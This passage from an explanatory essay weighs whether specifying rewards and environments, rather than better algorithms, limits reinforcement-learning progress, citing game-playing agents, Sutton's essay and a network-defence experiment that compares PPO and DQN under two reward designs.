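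### The case for and against the claim

The strongest argument for the bottleneck claim is that specifications usually have to be redone for each new problem, while good algorithms can be reused. Sokota and colleagues applied the techniques behind Ataraxos to a shorter version of Stratego, the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game dou dizhu, and set new records in all of them. Each game still needed its own simulator and scoring. As general methods improve and spread, the work left in entering a new field is increasingly to specify its rewards and model its environment.

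Barber and Denain hold that rewards and environments are the main limit for language-model agents. They cite Kevin Lu, who argues that scaling up training environments is one of the main challenges for further progress. Garrido-Merchán comes close to this view for games with several agents, treating the choice of reward structure as the most consequential design decision. Companies that sell environments also agree, though they have an interest in doing so.

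The strongest argument against the claim is that better algorithms reduce how much designers have to specify. The earlier Generals.io agent needed expert games and intermediate rewards, and the newer one did better without either. An apparent reward problem may therefore be a learning problem that designers have patched with extra rewards. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* makes the related argument that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. The teams behind Pluribus and Ataraxos also credit their breakthroughs largely to new algorithms. However, none of this shows that an algorithm can work out an objective that nobody has supplied.

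Bates and colleagues' network-defence experiments come close to a fair test of the claim, because they varied the reward and the algorithm separately. These are the average numbers of compromised machines when the two sides moved in random order, so lower is better:

| Reward | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| −1 for each compromised machine | 11.75 | 8 to 9 |
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 6.91 | Under 1.5 |

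Starting from the worst combination of reward and algorithm, changing only the reward prevented about five compromises, and changing only the algorithm prevented about three or four. Changing both prevented more than ten. Each change prevented more compromises when combined with the other, so neither the reward nor the algorithm was the bottleneck by itself.

The experiment used a simple simulated network, two standard algorithms and an attacker that followed fixed rules. It was possible because the researchers could count compromised machines. Crisis planning, where the bottleneck claim seems most plausible, has no equivalent measure, so nobody can yet run the same test there.
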